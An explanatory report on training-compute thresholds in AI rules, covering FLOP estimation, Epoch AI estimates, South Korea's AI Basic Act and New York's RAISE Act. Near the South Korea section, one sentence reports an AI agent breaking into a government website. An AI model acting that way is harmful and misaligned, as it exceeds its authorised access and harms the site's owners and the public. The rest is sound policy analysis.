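# Training-compute thresholds in AI rules outside the EU, California and the US federal government

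## What is a training-compute threshold, and who uses one?

A training-compute threshold is a specified amount of computation, such as 10^26 operations, above which a legal rule applies to an AI model or its developer. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, which means feeding it data and adjusting its internal numbers until it performs well. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) treats such thresholds as a simple decision rule that applies more scrutiny to whoever exceeds a fixed value.

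Legislators mostly want to regulate dangerous capability, which nobody can measure reliably before a model exists. But a developer can estimate how much computation a training run will need before it starts. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025), a review of proposed agreements, gives the usual two arguments for using compute as a stand-in. The first is that models trained with more compute tend to be more capable, a pattern researchers call scaling laws. The second is that compute comes from physical chips with few suppliers, so outsiders can in principle count it. The EU relies on the same link between compute and capability in the European Commission's *Recital 111*, part of the explanatory text of the EU AI Act.

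Training compute is only loosely linked to risk. Scholefield and colleagues report that, according to critics, scaling laws are patterns in past data, not laws of nature, and this limits compute as a proxy for risk. The alternatives also have problems. The number of parameters (a model's adjustable internal numbers) tracks training compute but is harder to monitor, no standard method exists for measuring the quality of training data, and capabilities are hard to predict. Defenders of thresholds therefore tend to claim only that compute works as a first filter, which picks out models that deserve a closer look without establishing that any of them is dangerous.

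### FLOP and FLOP/s

The unit in these rules is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is one addition or multiplication on a computer. FLOP/s, or operations per second, measures hardware speed. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), a proposal for an international pause mechanism, distinguishes the two but writes the speed unit as "FLOPS", which differs only in its capital S from "FLOPs", the common plural of FLOP. Many summaries of these laws confuse the two and give a speed where the law gives a total number of operations.

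The 2023 US executive order on AI, Executive Order 14110, set separate thresholds for training runs and computing clusters. The training threshold was a total of 10^26 operations. The cluster threshold, which *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes, applied to companies hosting clusters capable of more than 10^20 operations per second, with networking above 100 gigabits per second.

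A cluster running at a peak speed of 10^20 FLOP/s would perform 10^26 operations in a million seconds, or about 11.6 days. Real training runs are well below peak speed because chips spend time waiting for data from memory and from other chips. *Estimation*, a methods page from Epoch AI, the nonprofit institute that keeps the main public database of AI models, says large runs typically achieve 30 to 50 percent of peak speed. At that rate, the same run would take 23 to 39 days. A cluster a tenth as fast would take ten times as long, and it would stay under the limit on cluster speed even though its training run exceeded the limit on total operations.

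### How to estimate the total

For the language models that most of these rules have in view, a short formula gives a serviceable estimate:

training compute = 6 × parameters × training tokens

A token is a word or a fragment of one. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter that training takes for each token. Making a prediction takes about two (one multiplication and one addition), and working backwards through the calculation to find how each parameter should change takes about four more. Training a model with 10^12 parameters (a trillion) on 1.7 × 10^13 tokens (17 trillion) therefore takes 6 × 10^12 × 1.7 × 10^13, or 1.02 × 10^26 FLOP, just over the 10^26 threshold that several of these laws use. If the developer runs through the same data twice, the total doubles.

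Many recent models use only some of their parameters for any one token, a design called a mixture of experts. For these models, the formula should include only the parameters used per token. If the trillion-parameter model above used 10^11 parameters per token, its training would take about 10^25 FLOP, a tenth as much, although its advertised size would still be a trillion parameters. The formula also leaves out some of the computation for attention, the mechanism that relates tokens to one another. JAX's *All the Transformer Math You Need to Know*, an engineering guide, accepts that omission for training on shorter texts.

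When a developer has published its hardware but not its model's design, Epoch estimates training compute by multiplying the number of chips by the training time, the chips' peak speed and a utilization rate. OpenAI reported about 2,500 chip-days for ImageGPT, an image model from 2020. At a peak speed of 125 trillion operations per second and 30 percent utilization, the estimate is 8.1 × 10^21 FLOP.

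Both methods depend on conventions that a statute may not settle. Epoch AI counts a combined multiply-and-add as two operations, and a developer who counted it as one would report half the total. A more serious dispute is over what counts as training. Scholefield and colleagues note disagreement over whether to count only pre-training, the long first phase on a broad mass of data, or also later refinement and even the computation a model uses to answer questions. The experiments a company runs while developing a model could also count. The title of Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* refers only to the final training run. Epoch thinks GPT-5 probably used more compute than GPT-4.5 when experiments are included.

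### The four choices in any such rule

Most current and recent thresholds are either 10^25 or 10^26, a tenfold difference. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* estimates that training compute for leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, and at that rate a tenfold increase takes about 17 months. A fixed threshold therefore covers more models every year. Whether it should then go up or down depends on its purpose. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) expects the 10^26 threshold to rise over time so that it affects only a small number of leading systems. But developers also keep finding ways to get the same capability from less computation, so a regulator worried about a particular capability would have to lower the threshold to keep up. The EU Act lets the European Commission amend its threshold by delegated act, a form of secondary legislation.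 The text at ai-act-law.eu mentions algorithmic improvements and hardware efficiency as grounds.

Crossing a compute threshold can be enough by itself to trigger a duty. It can also create a presumption that the model is covered unless its developer shows otherwise, as in the EU. According to *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025), the developer of a model above the threshold may contest its classification with evidence about what the model can do. Compute can also be one of several conditions that must all be met before any duty applies, as in South Korea. These differences matter at least as much as where the threshold is set, because a model can be far above a threshold of the South Korean kind without its developer having any duty under the rule.

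Some laws add a **developer-size test**, such as one based on annual revenue, so that a university or small firm with one very large model avoids the heavier duties. The cost of training a particular model is a separate test with a similar purpose. SB 1047, the California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, combined a threshold of 10^26 operations with a training cost of 100 million dollars.

The duty triggered by crossing a threshold may be no more than telling a government that a training run has happened. In the EU it includes assessing and reducing systemic risk and reporting serious incidents. Some draft treaties would forbid the training run altogether. A low threshold with a light reporting duty may well burden developers less than a high threshold with a licence requirement, so the numbers alone are a poor guide to which rule is stricter.

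Governments mostly have to rely on developers to report their training compute accurately. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* found no independent technical mechanism in existing rules for checking reported figures or for detecting developers who avoid a threshold through distillation. Distillation means training a smaller model on a larger one's outputs so that it gains similar abilities.

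### Three reference points

The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose AI model (one able to perform many different tasks) has "high impact capabilities", and so poses systemic risk, if its training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP). Executive Order 14110 required developers to report training runs above 10^26 operations. President Trump rescinded the order on 20 January 2025 (Congressional Research Service, *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*). California's SB 53, which became law in 2025, sets its threshold for frontier models at 10^26 operations and reserves its heavier duties for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

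### Which models are above the lines?

In its most detailed public list, which runs to about mid-2025, Epoch AI judged that 33 models were trained with at least 10^25 FLOP. They include GPT-4 (2.1 × 10^25), Meta's Llama 3.1-405B (3.8 × 10^25) and several Chinese models, such as ByteDance's Doubao-pro. Another 22 models probably used less, but Epoch could not rule out that they reached 10^25 FLOP.

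Only two models on the list have estimates above 10^26: Grok-3, from Elon Musk's xAI, at 4.6 × 10^26, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, at 1.5 × 10^26. The Claude Opus 4 figure is little better than an informed guess. Epoch's note gives a probable range of 5 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^26, so the true figure could be on either side of the threshold. A more recent summary from Epoch AI lists Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10^26. No larger figure has become public since that release, probably more because of what companies disclose than because of what they train.

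These estimates are fairly reliable for open models, because the developer publishes the parameter and token counts that go into the formula. They are much less reliable for closed models. Only nine of the 33 models carry Epoch's high-precision label. Another eight, including OpenAI's o1 and o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, have no figure, only a judgement that they must have passed 10^25 given the company's hardware and how good the model is.

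For some closed models, Epoch estimates training compute from test scores, using a curve fitted to models whose compute is known. To check the method, Epoch hid the true values for known models and tried to recover them. The estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. That would be tolerable for research, but it can put a model on the wrong side of a legal threshold. Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 72B took 7.9 × 10^24 FLOP to train, which is under the EU's threshold, but the method estimated 1.5 × 10^25, which is over it.

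Epoch AI uses coarser labels in its wider database, where it describes "confident" entries as accurate within a factor of three in either direction, "likely" ones within a factor of ten and "speculative" ones within a factor of thirty. If a model has a "likely" estimate of 5 × 10^25, its actual training compute could be low enough to fall outside the EU's presumption or high enough to fall under California's law.

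An outsider also can't assume that a company's newest model is above a threshold because an older one came close. In its 2025 list, Epoch estimates GPT-4.5's training compute at 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP, with low precision. If that is right and GPT-5 used less, GPT-5's final training run was also under 10^26 FLOP.

The count will still grow. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) gives a central projection of about 30 notable models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030. For 2027, its cautious scenario gives about 10 and its aggressive one about 80. These projections exclude unannounced models and count a model and its later refinements once, so a regulator who treated each released version as a separate model would count more.

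### Who has adopted a number?

In July 2025, *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* described 10^26 as a standard that had emerged for additional scrutiny. Outside California and the rescinded federal order, South Korea and New York have that figure in law, but most of the other governments in the table have no compute figure at all. Compute limits are more common in privately drafted treaty proposals. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, compared eight proposals and found compute limits in four. The table lists those limits as a strict threshold, above which training is banned, and a lower monitored threshold, above which it needs approval or inspection.

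| Jurisdiction or text | Legal status | Compute number | Other or alternative tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea | AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026 | 10^26 FLOP | Further conditions, all of which must hold |
| New York | RAISE Act, effective 1 January 2027 | More than 10^26 operations | Developer-size test |
| Illinois and other US states | Differs by state | Differs by state | Developer revenue or spending in some texts |
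| United Kingdom | No frontier AI statute | None | Voluntary testing by the AI Security Institute |
| Australia | Government plans, no frontier AI statute | None | Existing law and a public safety institute |
| Brazil | Bill, passed by the Senate in December 2024 | None | Categories of risk |
| Canada | Bill lapsed in January 2025 | None | Likely effects of a system's use |
| Japan | AI Promotion Act, in force since 2025 | None | Guidance and voluntary cooperation |
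| Singapore | Voluntary frameworks | None | Guidance and testing tools |
| India | Guidelines | None | Existing law and voluntary measures |
| China | Binding rules in force | None | Filing: providers submit services or algorithms for review or record |
| International codes and conventions | Voluntary codes; a Council of Europe convention | None | Verbal descriptions of the systems covered |
| Draft treaties | Private proposals | Strict: 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP; monitored: 10^22 to 10^25 FLOP (Koopmanschap and Barten) | Limits on hardware speed in some drafts |

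## How does South Korea's threshold work, and does any model meet it?

South Korea's AI Basic Act imposes safety duties on developers of AI systems that meet three conditions, one of which is training compute of at least 10^26 FLOP. The National Assembly passed the Act (some English sources call it the AI Framework Act) in December 2024, and it took effect on 22 January 2026. That week, The Korea Herald reported that the government believed no existing model, in Korea or abroad, met the criteria. Public estimates already put at least two models above 10^26 FLOP, so the government either doubted those estimates or thought the models failed another condition.

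### From the statute to the safety notice

Article 32 of the Act, "Obligation to ensure AI safety", applies to systems whose cumulative training compute reaches "the standard prescribed by Presidential Decree". That decree, the Enforcement Decree, sets the figure of 10^26 and the other two conditions. The English title is from the Korea Legislation Research Institute's contents list (2026), and the translation of the quoted wording is from October 2025 comments by the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a US trade group.

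Article 32(3) leaves the practical detail to a notice from the science minister, which was still a draft in August 2026. In *「인공지능 안전성 확보 의무 이행방법에 관한 고시」 제정안에 관한 의견서* (2026), the Business Software Alliance (BSA), whose members include Microsoft, OpenAI and Amazon Web Services, asked the ministry to hold the notice back until a review of the whole Act had finished. The ministry has also issued non-binding guidelines that contain much of the working detail.

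| Layer | Status | What it fixes |
|---|---|---|
| Article 32 of the Act | In force since 22 January 2026 | That a compute threshold applies, and the duties in outline |
| Enforcement Decree | In force since 22 January 2026 | The figure of 10^26 and the two further conditions |
| Safety notice under Article 32(3) | Draft in August 2026 | How to count compute, who is responsible after a modification, deadlines for incident reports |
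| Ministry guidelines | Issued, not binding | How to run risk management and incident response |

### Three conditions, all of them required

김 (2026), in *프런티어 AI, 규제 틀 안으로…안전관리 의무화 확산*, a ZDNet Korea report from November, gives the conditions in the decree as follows:

1. The system's cumulative training compute is at least 10^26 FLOP.
2. The system uses state-of-the-art AI technology.
3. The system poses a risk of broad and grave effects on life, physical safety and basic rights.

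The compute condition applies to total compute, but Eichen's guide to the Act for the privacy association IAPP and BSA's earlier comment on the draft decree, *「인공지능 발전과 신뢰 기반 조성 등에 관한 기본법」시행령 (안)에 관한 의견서* (2025), both give the unit as operations per second.

The other two conditions use phrases that have no obvious measure. BSA's 2025 comment also quotes their official wording, as drafted that December. In translation, the system must apply "the most advanced" (최첨단) of the AI technologies currently in use and carry a risk of "broad and grave effects on human life, physical safety and fundamental rights".

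The word "currently" means that the state-of-the-art condition changes over time. A technique that is advanced in 2026 may be routine by 2028, and an unchanged model built on it could then drop out of the rule. This partly offsets the tendency of a fixed compute figure to cover more models every year. It also makes it harder for developers to be certain whether the rule applies to them, because they can calculate their training compute but have to argue about whether their technology is still the most advanced.

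The risk condition is even more open to interpretation. The Korean text that BSA quotes joins life, physical safety and fundamental rights with "and" (및), while Eichen's English summary has "or". On a strict reading of "and", a model that threatened privacy on a huge scale but endangered nobody's life would fall outside the rule. The looser reading could cover a wide range of risks, since the rights in the Korean constitution include equality, choice of occupation, privacy, expression and property, as BSA points out in another context.

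Unlike the EU's threshold, Korea's 10^26 threshold creates no presumption, so a developer above it can conclude that its system does not meet one of the other conditions. The developer apparently makes that judgement first, since Eichen describes a filing deadline that runs from the date of the determination. For "high-impact AI", a separate category for sensitive uses such as energy, health care and lending, Article 33 lets a company ask the ministry to confirm whether its system qualifies. BSA wanted a similar process for Article 32, in which a developer could submit test results and technical documents to show that its model posed no such risk. The ministry does run a help desk that advises companies on whether the law covers them.

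### What a covered developer must do

The first duty is to identify, assess and mitigate risks across the system's lifecycle. Eichen takes the details from the decree and the ministry's guidelines. The developer looks for systemic risks, errors, bias, security weaknesses and possible misuse, drawing on research, past incidents and red-team tests (deliberate attempts to make a system misbehave). It documents its assessments and updates them every quarter. The assessors must come from several disciplines and work independently of the development, business and marketing teams. They consider how severe, likely, frequent and manageable each risk is. More serious risks go through a stricter approval process. The developer repeats the assessment after each mitigation to see whether the mitigation worked.

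The developer must also set up a system for monitoring and responding to safety incidents. It has to define in advance what counts as an incident, watch for early signs, appoint a dedicated response team and train everyone involved in the system's lifecycle. Eichen's examples of incidents include loss of control over a system, harmful outputs and accidental exposure of personal data. The developer must notify the ministry within 24 hours of learning of an incident, report on its initial response within seven days and report on the resolution within 15. According to BSA, the draft notice sets the same deadlines and counts the seven and 15 days from the first report.

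Finally, the developer submits the results to the science minister. According to Eichen, it must do so within three months of determining whether the system meets the conditions, and must submit again within one month if a modification increases the risk or new risks come to light. The developer does not need the ministry's permission to train or release the model.

These duties fall on the company that trained the system. Businesses that only build services on it have no duties under Article 32, but they can become responsible if they substantially modify the system. Eichen's examples include retraining at least a third of the parameters (his text has "retaining", presumably a typo), fine-tuning that changes the system's scope or risks, and combining the system with a high-impact use. The Act also applies to foreign companies whose systems affect users in Korea. Large foreign companies with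 no Korean address must appoint a domestic representative, for instance if their annual revenue exceeds 1 trillion won or they have at least a million daily users there.

### Enforcement and the grace period

Article 40 of the Act allows the ministry to demand data, to inspect premises when it suspects a violation and to issue a corrective order when it confirms one. Article 43 allows fines for failing to appoint a domestic representative, failing to tell users that they are dealing with generative or high-impact AI, and disobeying a corrective order, according to *One Law Sets South Korea's AI Policy*, a 2025 analysis by the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a US think tank. The ministry could therefore fine a developer for neglecting the safety duties only if the developer then disobeyed a corrective order.

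The maximum fine is 30 million won, or about $20,300. For a company with revenue of 1 trillion won, that is 0.003 percent of a year's revenue, so any deterrent for a frontier developer must come mostly from the investigation and the publicity. BSA complained more about those than about the fine in its 2025 comment. The Korea Herald reports that the law has no criminal penalties. This is true for breaches of the developers' safety duties, but under Article 42, people who leak business secrets they learned while carrying out duties under the Act can be imprisoned for up to three years.

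Enforcement of even these light duties is largely on hold. The ministry announced a grace period of at least a year, which it may extend, during which it will not investigate companies or impose administrative sanctions. The International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act*, a US government guide for exporters, mentions an exception for serious social harm, such as loss of life or human-rights violations. Eichen adds that the ministry can still issue corrective orders in this period. The duties have been law since January 2026, but a developer that ignores them would not ordinarily be fined before late January 2027.

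Industry groups had asked for different kinds of relief. CCIA wanted a six-month to one-year moratorium on enforcement, and ITIF wanted warnings before fines. BSA wanted the ministry to suspend the provisions themselves, because if it paused only fines, companies would still have a legal duty to comply and could still be inspected. The ministry kept the provisions in force but paused most investigations as well as fines, which addresses much of BSA's practical complaint.

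### How the test reached its present form

The ministry issued its first draft of the decree on 8 September 2025. Draft Article 23 already included the figure of 10^26, but this was the only condition the decree spelled out. For the rest, the draft referred to standards that the minister would announce in light of the level of technology and risk. A separate draft notice on safety contained the state-of-the-art and risk conditions. CCIA asked the ministry to move the criteria from what it called "low-tier guidelines" into the decree.

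A revised draft followed in November. Judging by BSA's response, its main change was a stricter rule on labelling AI-generated content, and the compute figure stayed the same. When comments closed on 22 December 2025, BSA still described the two extra conditions as part of the draft notice. Its August 2026 comment places all three conditions in the decree, as does 김. The ministry therefore seems to have moved the two conditions into the decree, as CCIA had asked, most likely when it finalized the decree in January. CCIA's letter may or may not have been the reason. The move makes the conditions somewhat harder to change, because a minister can rewrite a notice without going back to the president.

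The closest thing to an official reason for the 10^26 threshold is a remark by Kim Kyeong-man, the deputy minister responsible for AI policy, two days before the Act took effect. He told reporters that the ministry was working from "the most basic level of global consensus". He was explaining why South Korea had safety duties for frontier AI at all, not why it chose 10^26 over the EU's 10^25. The ministry may have chosen 10^26 because it matches the rescinded US executive order and California's SB 53, and because a high threshold suits what it describes as a "minimum regulation" approach, but this is an inference. ITIF, CCIA and BSA all criticize the threshold without citing any official argument for the number.

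The decree changed again in the summer of 2026, after the Assembly amended the Act, but the three-condition test stayed the same in substance. Shin & Kim's *AI 산업 육성 강화를 위한 AI기본법 시행령 개정안 입법예고* (2026), a law firm's summary of the proposal published that May, gives 21 July as the effective date. None of the changes it describes concerns the test. One widens the definition of groups at a disadvantage in using AI to include jobseekers and farmers, among others, and another sets up a process for identifying AI products that public buyers should consider first. Eichen listed the same three conditions before July, BSA gave 10^26 as the current figure in August, and 김 repeated all three conditions in November.

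### Does any model qualify?

The government did not say which condition excluded existing models. The Korea Herald's report suggests it was compute, because it attributes the rule's narrow reach to "technical thresholds" such as cumulative training computation. If so, the exclusion is hard to reconcile with public estimates. Epoch AI's compute estimates for Grok-3 and Grok 4, which xAI released well before January 2026, would both have to be more than four times too high for the models to fall below the threshold. That is more than the error Epoch allows for its "confident" estimates but less than it allows for its "likely" ones.

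So the ministry could be right about compute, but only if the best public estimates are badly wrong in the same direction. It might also have declined to rely on outside estimates until a developer confirmed its own total. The counting method does little to explain the discrepancy. The draft notice includes data preprocessing and fine-tuning, which raises totals, but it also lets developers leave out computation that did not materially improve performance.

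The state-of-the-art condition could not exclude every model by itself, because some system is always using the most advanced technology in use. Combined with the compute condition, it could exclude every model if those above 10^26 had all been overtaken by January 2026 by models that used less compute. Epoch's view that GPT-5's final training run used less compute than GPT-4.5's makes this more plausible. But Grok 4, xAI's largest known model, was only about six months old at that point, and the draft wording concerns the technology a system applies, not its rank among competitors. Only a very demanding reading would exclude Grok 4 as no longer state of the art.

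The risk condition is the most plausible explanation. The ministry can accept the compute estimates and still conclude that no current model threatens broad and grave harm, and the wording gives it broad discretion to do so. If this was the ministry's reasoning, the risk condition keeps models out of the Korean rule, not the 10^26 threshold, and a model trained with ten times as much compute would not automatically be covered.

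A judgement of that kind can quickly become outdated. 김 reports that OpenAI notified the Australian government in September 2026 that an AI agent had broken into a government website. Such an intrusion makes it harder to argue that no model risks having a grave effect on anyone's life or safety, although it is not in itself such an effect.

There is no clear sign that the ministry has changed its January view that no model meets the test. 김's November article describes the test but neither names a model that meets it nor repeats the claim that none does. BSA's August comment warns that companies would have to build risk-assessment and reporting procedures that a later amendment might make useless. This suggests its members are not sure they fall outside the rule, though some may be more worried about becoming liable by modifying someone else's model. The January view was a reported opinion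 about the models that existed that month, and it does not exempt any developer.

### Objections to the threshold

All three organizations argue that compute is a poor proxy for risk, and ITIF makes the case at greatest length. Compute measures the resources used to train a model, not what happens when people use it. Different kinds of AI need very different amounts, so a threshold that covers large language models may miss a powerful vision model, while a lower one would cover many harmless systems. Fine-tuning can also make a model far more consequential with little additional compute. ITIF wants the Assembly to remove compute from Article 32 and have South Korea's AI Safety Institute test systems after release, track failures and publish what it finds.

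The cumulative test partly addresses this. A large but harmless model should fail the risk condition, so 10^26 FLOP works only as a first filter. BSA overlooks this in its 2025 comment when it objects that the rule treats every heavily trained model as high-impact, even though it quotes the two extra conditions just before. But the test misses any dangerous model trained with less than 10^26 FLOP, because the compute condition excludes it before anyone considers the risk. ITIF's proposal would cover such a model, though only after the public had started using it, whereas the duties in Article 32 begin during development. South Korea could keep the threshold and also adopt ITIF's proposal, since Article 12 of the Act already provides for the institute.

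CCIA argues that the Korean threshold would miss DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model it considers comparable in capability to models the rule would cover, because DeepSeek-V3 was trained with much less compute. CCIA offers no test results for the comparison, but it is right that a compute threshold can miss capable models. Lowering the threshold would catch some of them but also cover many more developers. As a fallback, CCIA asked for a periodic review of the threshold. BSA worries that repeated revisions would make investment hard to plan, especially for smaller firms. Few small firms will ever train a model on this scale, so for them the concern is mainly about modifying other companies' models.

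CCIA also objects on trade grounds. It says the threshold would fall mostly on American companies while sparing Korean and Chinese competitors, and that this could breach South Korea's commitments under World Trade Organization rules and its free trade agreement with the United States. CCIA is probably right about the effect, at least at first, because the models that Epoch puts above 10^26 all come from American developers. But the condition does not mention nationality, and a Korean or Chinese developer that trained at the same scale would face the same rule. If the government is right that no model qualifies, the rule does not yet burden any company. CCIA itself says that the requirements are "not onerous" and match what the industry already does voluntarily.

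BSA's strongest criticism concerns companies that modify a model. Under the draft notice, a business that brings a system within the rule through a "substantial modification", which the draft does not define, takes on all the duties in Article 32. Suppose a developer trains a model with 9.9 × 10^25 FLOP and a customer fine-tunes it with another 10^24, bringing the total to exactly 10^26. If the modification counts as substantial and the system meets the other conditions, the customer must assess risks across the whole lifecycle, including training decisions that it had no part in and can't inspect. The original developer, which did 99 percent of the computation, has no duties under Article 32. BSA proposes limiting the customer's responsibility to risks that arise from its own changes. That seems right, and it would not weaken the threshold for anyone who trains a large model from scratch.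 But nobody would be responsible for the original model's risks unless the ministry also found a way to cover the first developer.

BSA and CCIA want the duties to apply to models rather than systems. One language model can be used in hundreds of products, from translation tools to chatbots, and CCIA fears that the model's developer would have to repeat the same risk assessment for each one. Their reading fits the threshold better than the Act's word "system" does, because the threshold measures training computation, and training produces the model. In August 2026 BSA was still asking the ministry to clarify the point. CCIA also asked the ministry to exclude fine-tuned versions altogether, which the draft notice does not do.

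BSA separately criticizes the incident deadlines. It contrasts the 24 hours in the draft notice with California's SB 53, which generally allows 15 days and requires a report within 24 hours only when there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury. It also says that 15 days may be too short to find the cause of an incident, measure the damage and plan how to prevent another. The 24-hour limit is easier to defend, because companies initially only have to report that an incident has happened. But the draft doesn't specify whether the 24 hours start when a company first suspects an incident or when it confirms one. BSA adds that a broad definition of reportable risk could lead developers to look for fewer risks.

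The ministry has responded to most of these criticisms by promising to review the Act. In January Kim Kyeong-man told reporters that the Assembly had passed the law because the country needed a foundation for further discussion, not because the law was perfect. In March the ministry set up a study group of academics, industry associations and civil society organizations to identify improvements. BSA, a member of the group, expects it to consider which companies should bear the duties, whether the duties should apply to models or systems, and whether cumulative compute is still a suitable criterion.

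## Why did New York keep the compute test and drop the cost tests?

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act applies to AI models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and its heavier duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The version lawmakers passed in June 2025 also had three tests based on computing cost. The legislature removed all three in 2026, when it rewrote the act to bring it closer to California's SB 53. California already had the 10^26 threshold and the revenue test but no cost tests, which is the most likely reason New York kept the compute threshold and dropped the cost tests.

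### The two versions

The Senate passed the original bill on 12 June 2025 by a near-unanimous vote, according to IAPP's *NY sends AI frontier model bill to the governor's desk*. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after lawmakers agreed to amend it. She signed the amendment on 27 March 2026, as the law firm Wiley reports in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The amendment repealed and replaced the entire original article. The table compares the bill passed in June, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), with its replacement, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*.

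| | As passed in 2025 | As amended in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier model | More than 10^26 operations and a compute cost above $100 million, or distilled from such a model at a compute cost above $5 million | A foundation model trained with more than 10^26 operations |
| Who has duties | Developers that trained a frontier model and spent over $100 million in total on compute for frontier models | All frontier developers, with extra duties for those whose revenue exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year |
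| Release of dangerous models | Banned if it would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm | No ban |
| Maximum penalty | $10 million, then $30 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Start date | 90 days after becoming law | 1 January 2027 |

Under the amended RAISE Act, a company must be a frontier developer before it can be a large frontier developer, so a bank with $50 billion in revenue has no duties under the act unless it trains a model with more than 10^26 operations. Many summaries give the impression that revenue replaced compute altogether. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*, for example, defines large frontier developers simply as companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* describes the revenue test as replacing a "compute-based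 definition" of large developers. This description is defensible, because the old definition counted spending on compute, but it is easy to misread.

Other summaries get the history wrong. The *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* alert lists the compute threshold as a 2026 addition, although the 2025 text already had it. A National Law Review article written before the amendment passed combines the new revenue test with the old $100 million cost test, but neither version has both.

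The amended act is clearer than the original about how to count compute. The total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) or other material modification by the developer. Both integer and floating-point operations count. The act also covers a developer from the start of a training run if the developer intends to use more than 10^26 operations.

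The definition of a frontier developer also refers to the computing power that "the person has used, or intends to use". On the natural reading, a customer who fine-tunes someone else's model with a little extra compute does not become a frontier developer. New York therefore seems to avoid the problem that BSA found in South Korea's draft notice, where a small modification could make the customer responsible for the whole model.

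### How the cost test worked

The 2025 act defined a model's compute cost as the cost of the compute used in its final training run, at the average published US price of cloud computing when training began. The developer had to make a reasonable estimate of this cost. Salaries, training data, preliminary experiments and abandoned runs did not count.

An advantage of using cloud prices is that the same training run has the same cost whoever carries it out. Otherwise, a company that owns its data centres might report costs well below what a renter pays, and a start-up might get a discount from an investor that sells computing. *RTFB*, a commentary on the bill from the online forum LessWrong, called the definition "as clear and generous as one could hope".

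The original act's cost test left developers to decide which cloud prices to average, and cloud companies rent out many kinds of chip, by the hour or on long contracts. Published prices can also be higher than what the largest customers pay. A developer using chips of its own design that no cloud company rents out would have had to choose a substitute. It was also unclear whether the "final training run" included later refinement, which the amended act explicitly counts towards its compute total.

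The more basic weakness is that computing gets cheaper while the dollar amount in the statute stays the same. Suppose a developer trains a model with 1.44 × 10^26 operations on chips with a peak speed of 10^15 operations per second. At 40 percent of peak speed, each chip performs 1.44 × 10^18 operations an hour, so the run takes 100 million chip-hours. The table shows what that run would cost in two years, using invented prices for each.

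| Training begins | Price per chip-hour | Compute cost | Operations that $100 million buys | Frontier model under the 2025 act? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | $1.50 | $150 million | 9.6 × 10^25 | Yes |
| Year 3 | $0.90 | $90 million | 1.6 × 10^26 | No |

In year 1, every run that passes the compute test on these chips also passes the cost test, so the cost test makes no difference. By year 3, a developer can use up to 1.6 × 10^26 operations before the act applies, so the effective threshold has risen by 60 percent without a vote. Newer chips that perform more operations per dollar have the same effect, even if their hourly price is higher. Because the act used prices from the start of training, the year 1 model would stay covered, but an identical model trained two years later would not be.

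Adding a cost test to a compute test gives capable models another way to fall outside the rule, and a model is no less dangerous because it was cheap to train. A cost test might still appeal to a legislature that wanted to regulate only the biggest spenders, because it would offset the growing number of models that a fixed compute threshold covers.

Dropping the cost condition therefore widened the definition of a frontier model. The amended act covers the year 3 model in the example, which the 2025 act did not.

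The revenue test narrows the law by exempting companies with lower revenue from the heavier duties. Revenue is easier to check than compute cost, because it appears in a company's accounts and doesn't depend on the price of chips. But a start-up with several billion dollars from investors could train a model using 3 × 10^26 operations before it sold anything. At either price in the table, the 2025 act would have imposed all its duties on that company. Under the amended act, the company has only the lighter duties until the calendar year after its revenue, including that of any affiliates, passes $500 million. Because that threshold is fixed, inflation will gradually bring smaller companies above it.

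### Why the legislature changed the tests

Hochul said the 2025 bill was too vague. In her signing memorandum, she warned of "broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity" (quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026). Davis Wright Tremaine presents alignment with California's law as the answer to that concern. Another law firm, Davis Polk, reports that she approved the act on the condition that amendments bring it closer to California's.

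Neither explanation is specifically about the cost tests. Adopting California's definitions would have removed the cost tests and the distillation clause together, without anyone having to argue against either. This is an inference, but it fits the result better than the complaint about vagueness does, because the cost tests had a formula, even if it left room for discretion, while the ban on releasing models that posed an "unreasonable risk" was much harder to apply.

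Ha (2025) reports in *New York Governor Kathy Hochul signs RAISE Act to regulate AI safety* that Hochul proposed scaling the bill back after lobbying by the technology industry. Lobbying could well explain the lower penalties and the removal of the release ban. It is a less convincing explanation for dropping the $100 million condition on individual models, because that change made the law cover more models.

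Federal politics may have made a common standard more attractive. Congress was considering a block on state AI laws when New York's Senate passed the bill, and President Trump signed an executive order against state AI regulation days before Hochul signed the bill. A state whose law resembles California's is harder to accuse of adding to a patchwork of conflicting rules.

The sponsors' reasoning is clearest in the findings at the start of the amended act. The legislature found that large developers already publish safety frameworks voluntarily, but that not all of them provide consistent and sufficient information, so disclosure should be mandatory. That argument for transparency duties would support either way of deciding who has them. The favourable comment in *RTFB* suggests that the cost definition was not an obvious target for criticism among people concerned with AI safety.

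### What went with the distillation clause

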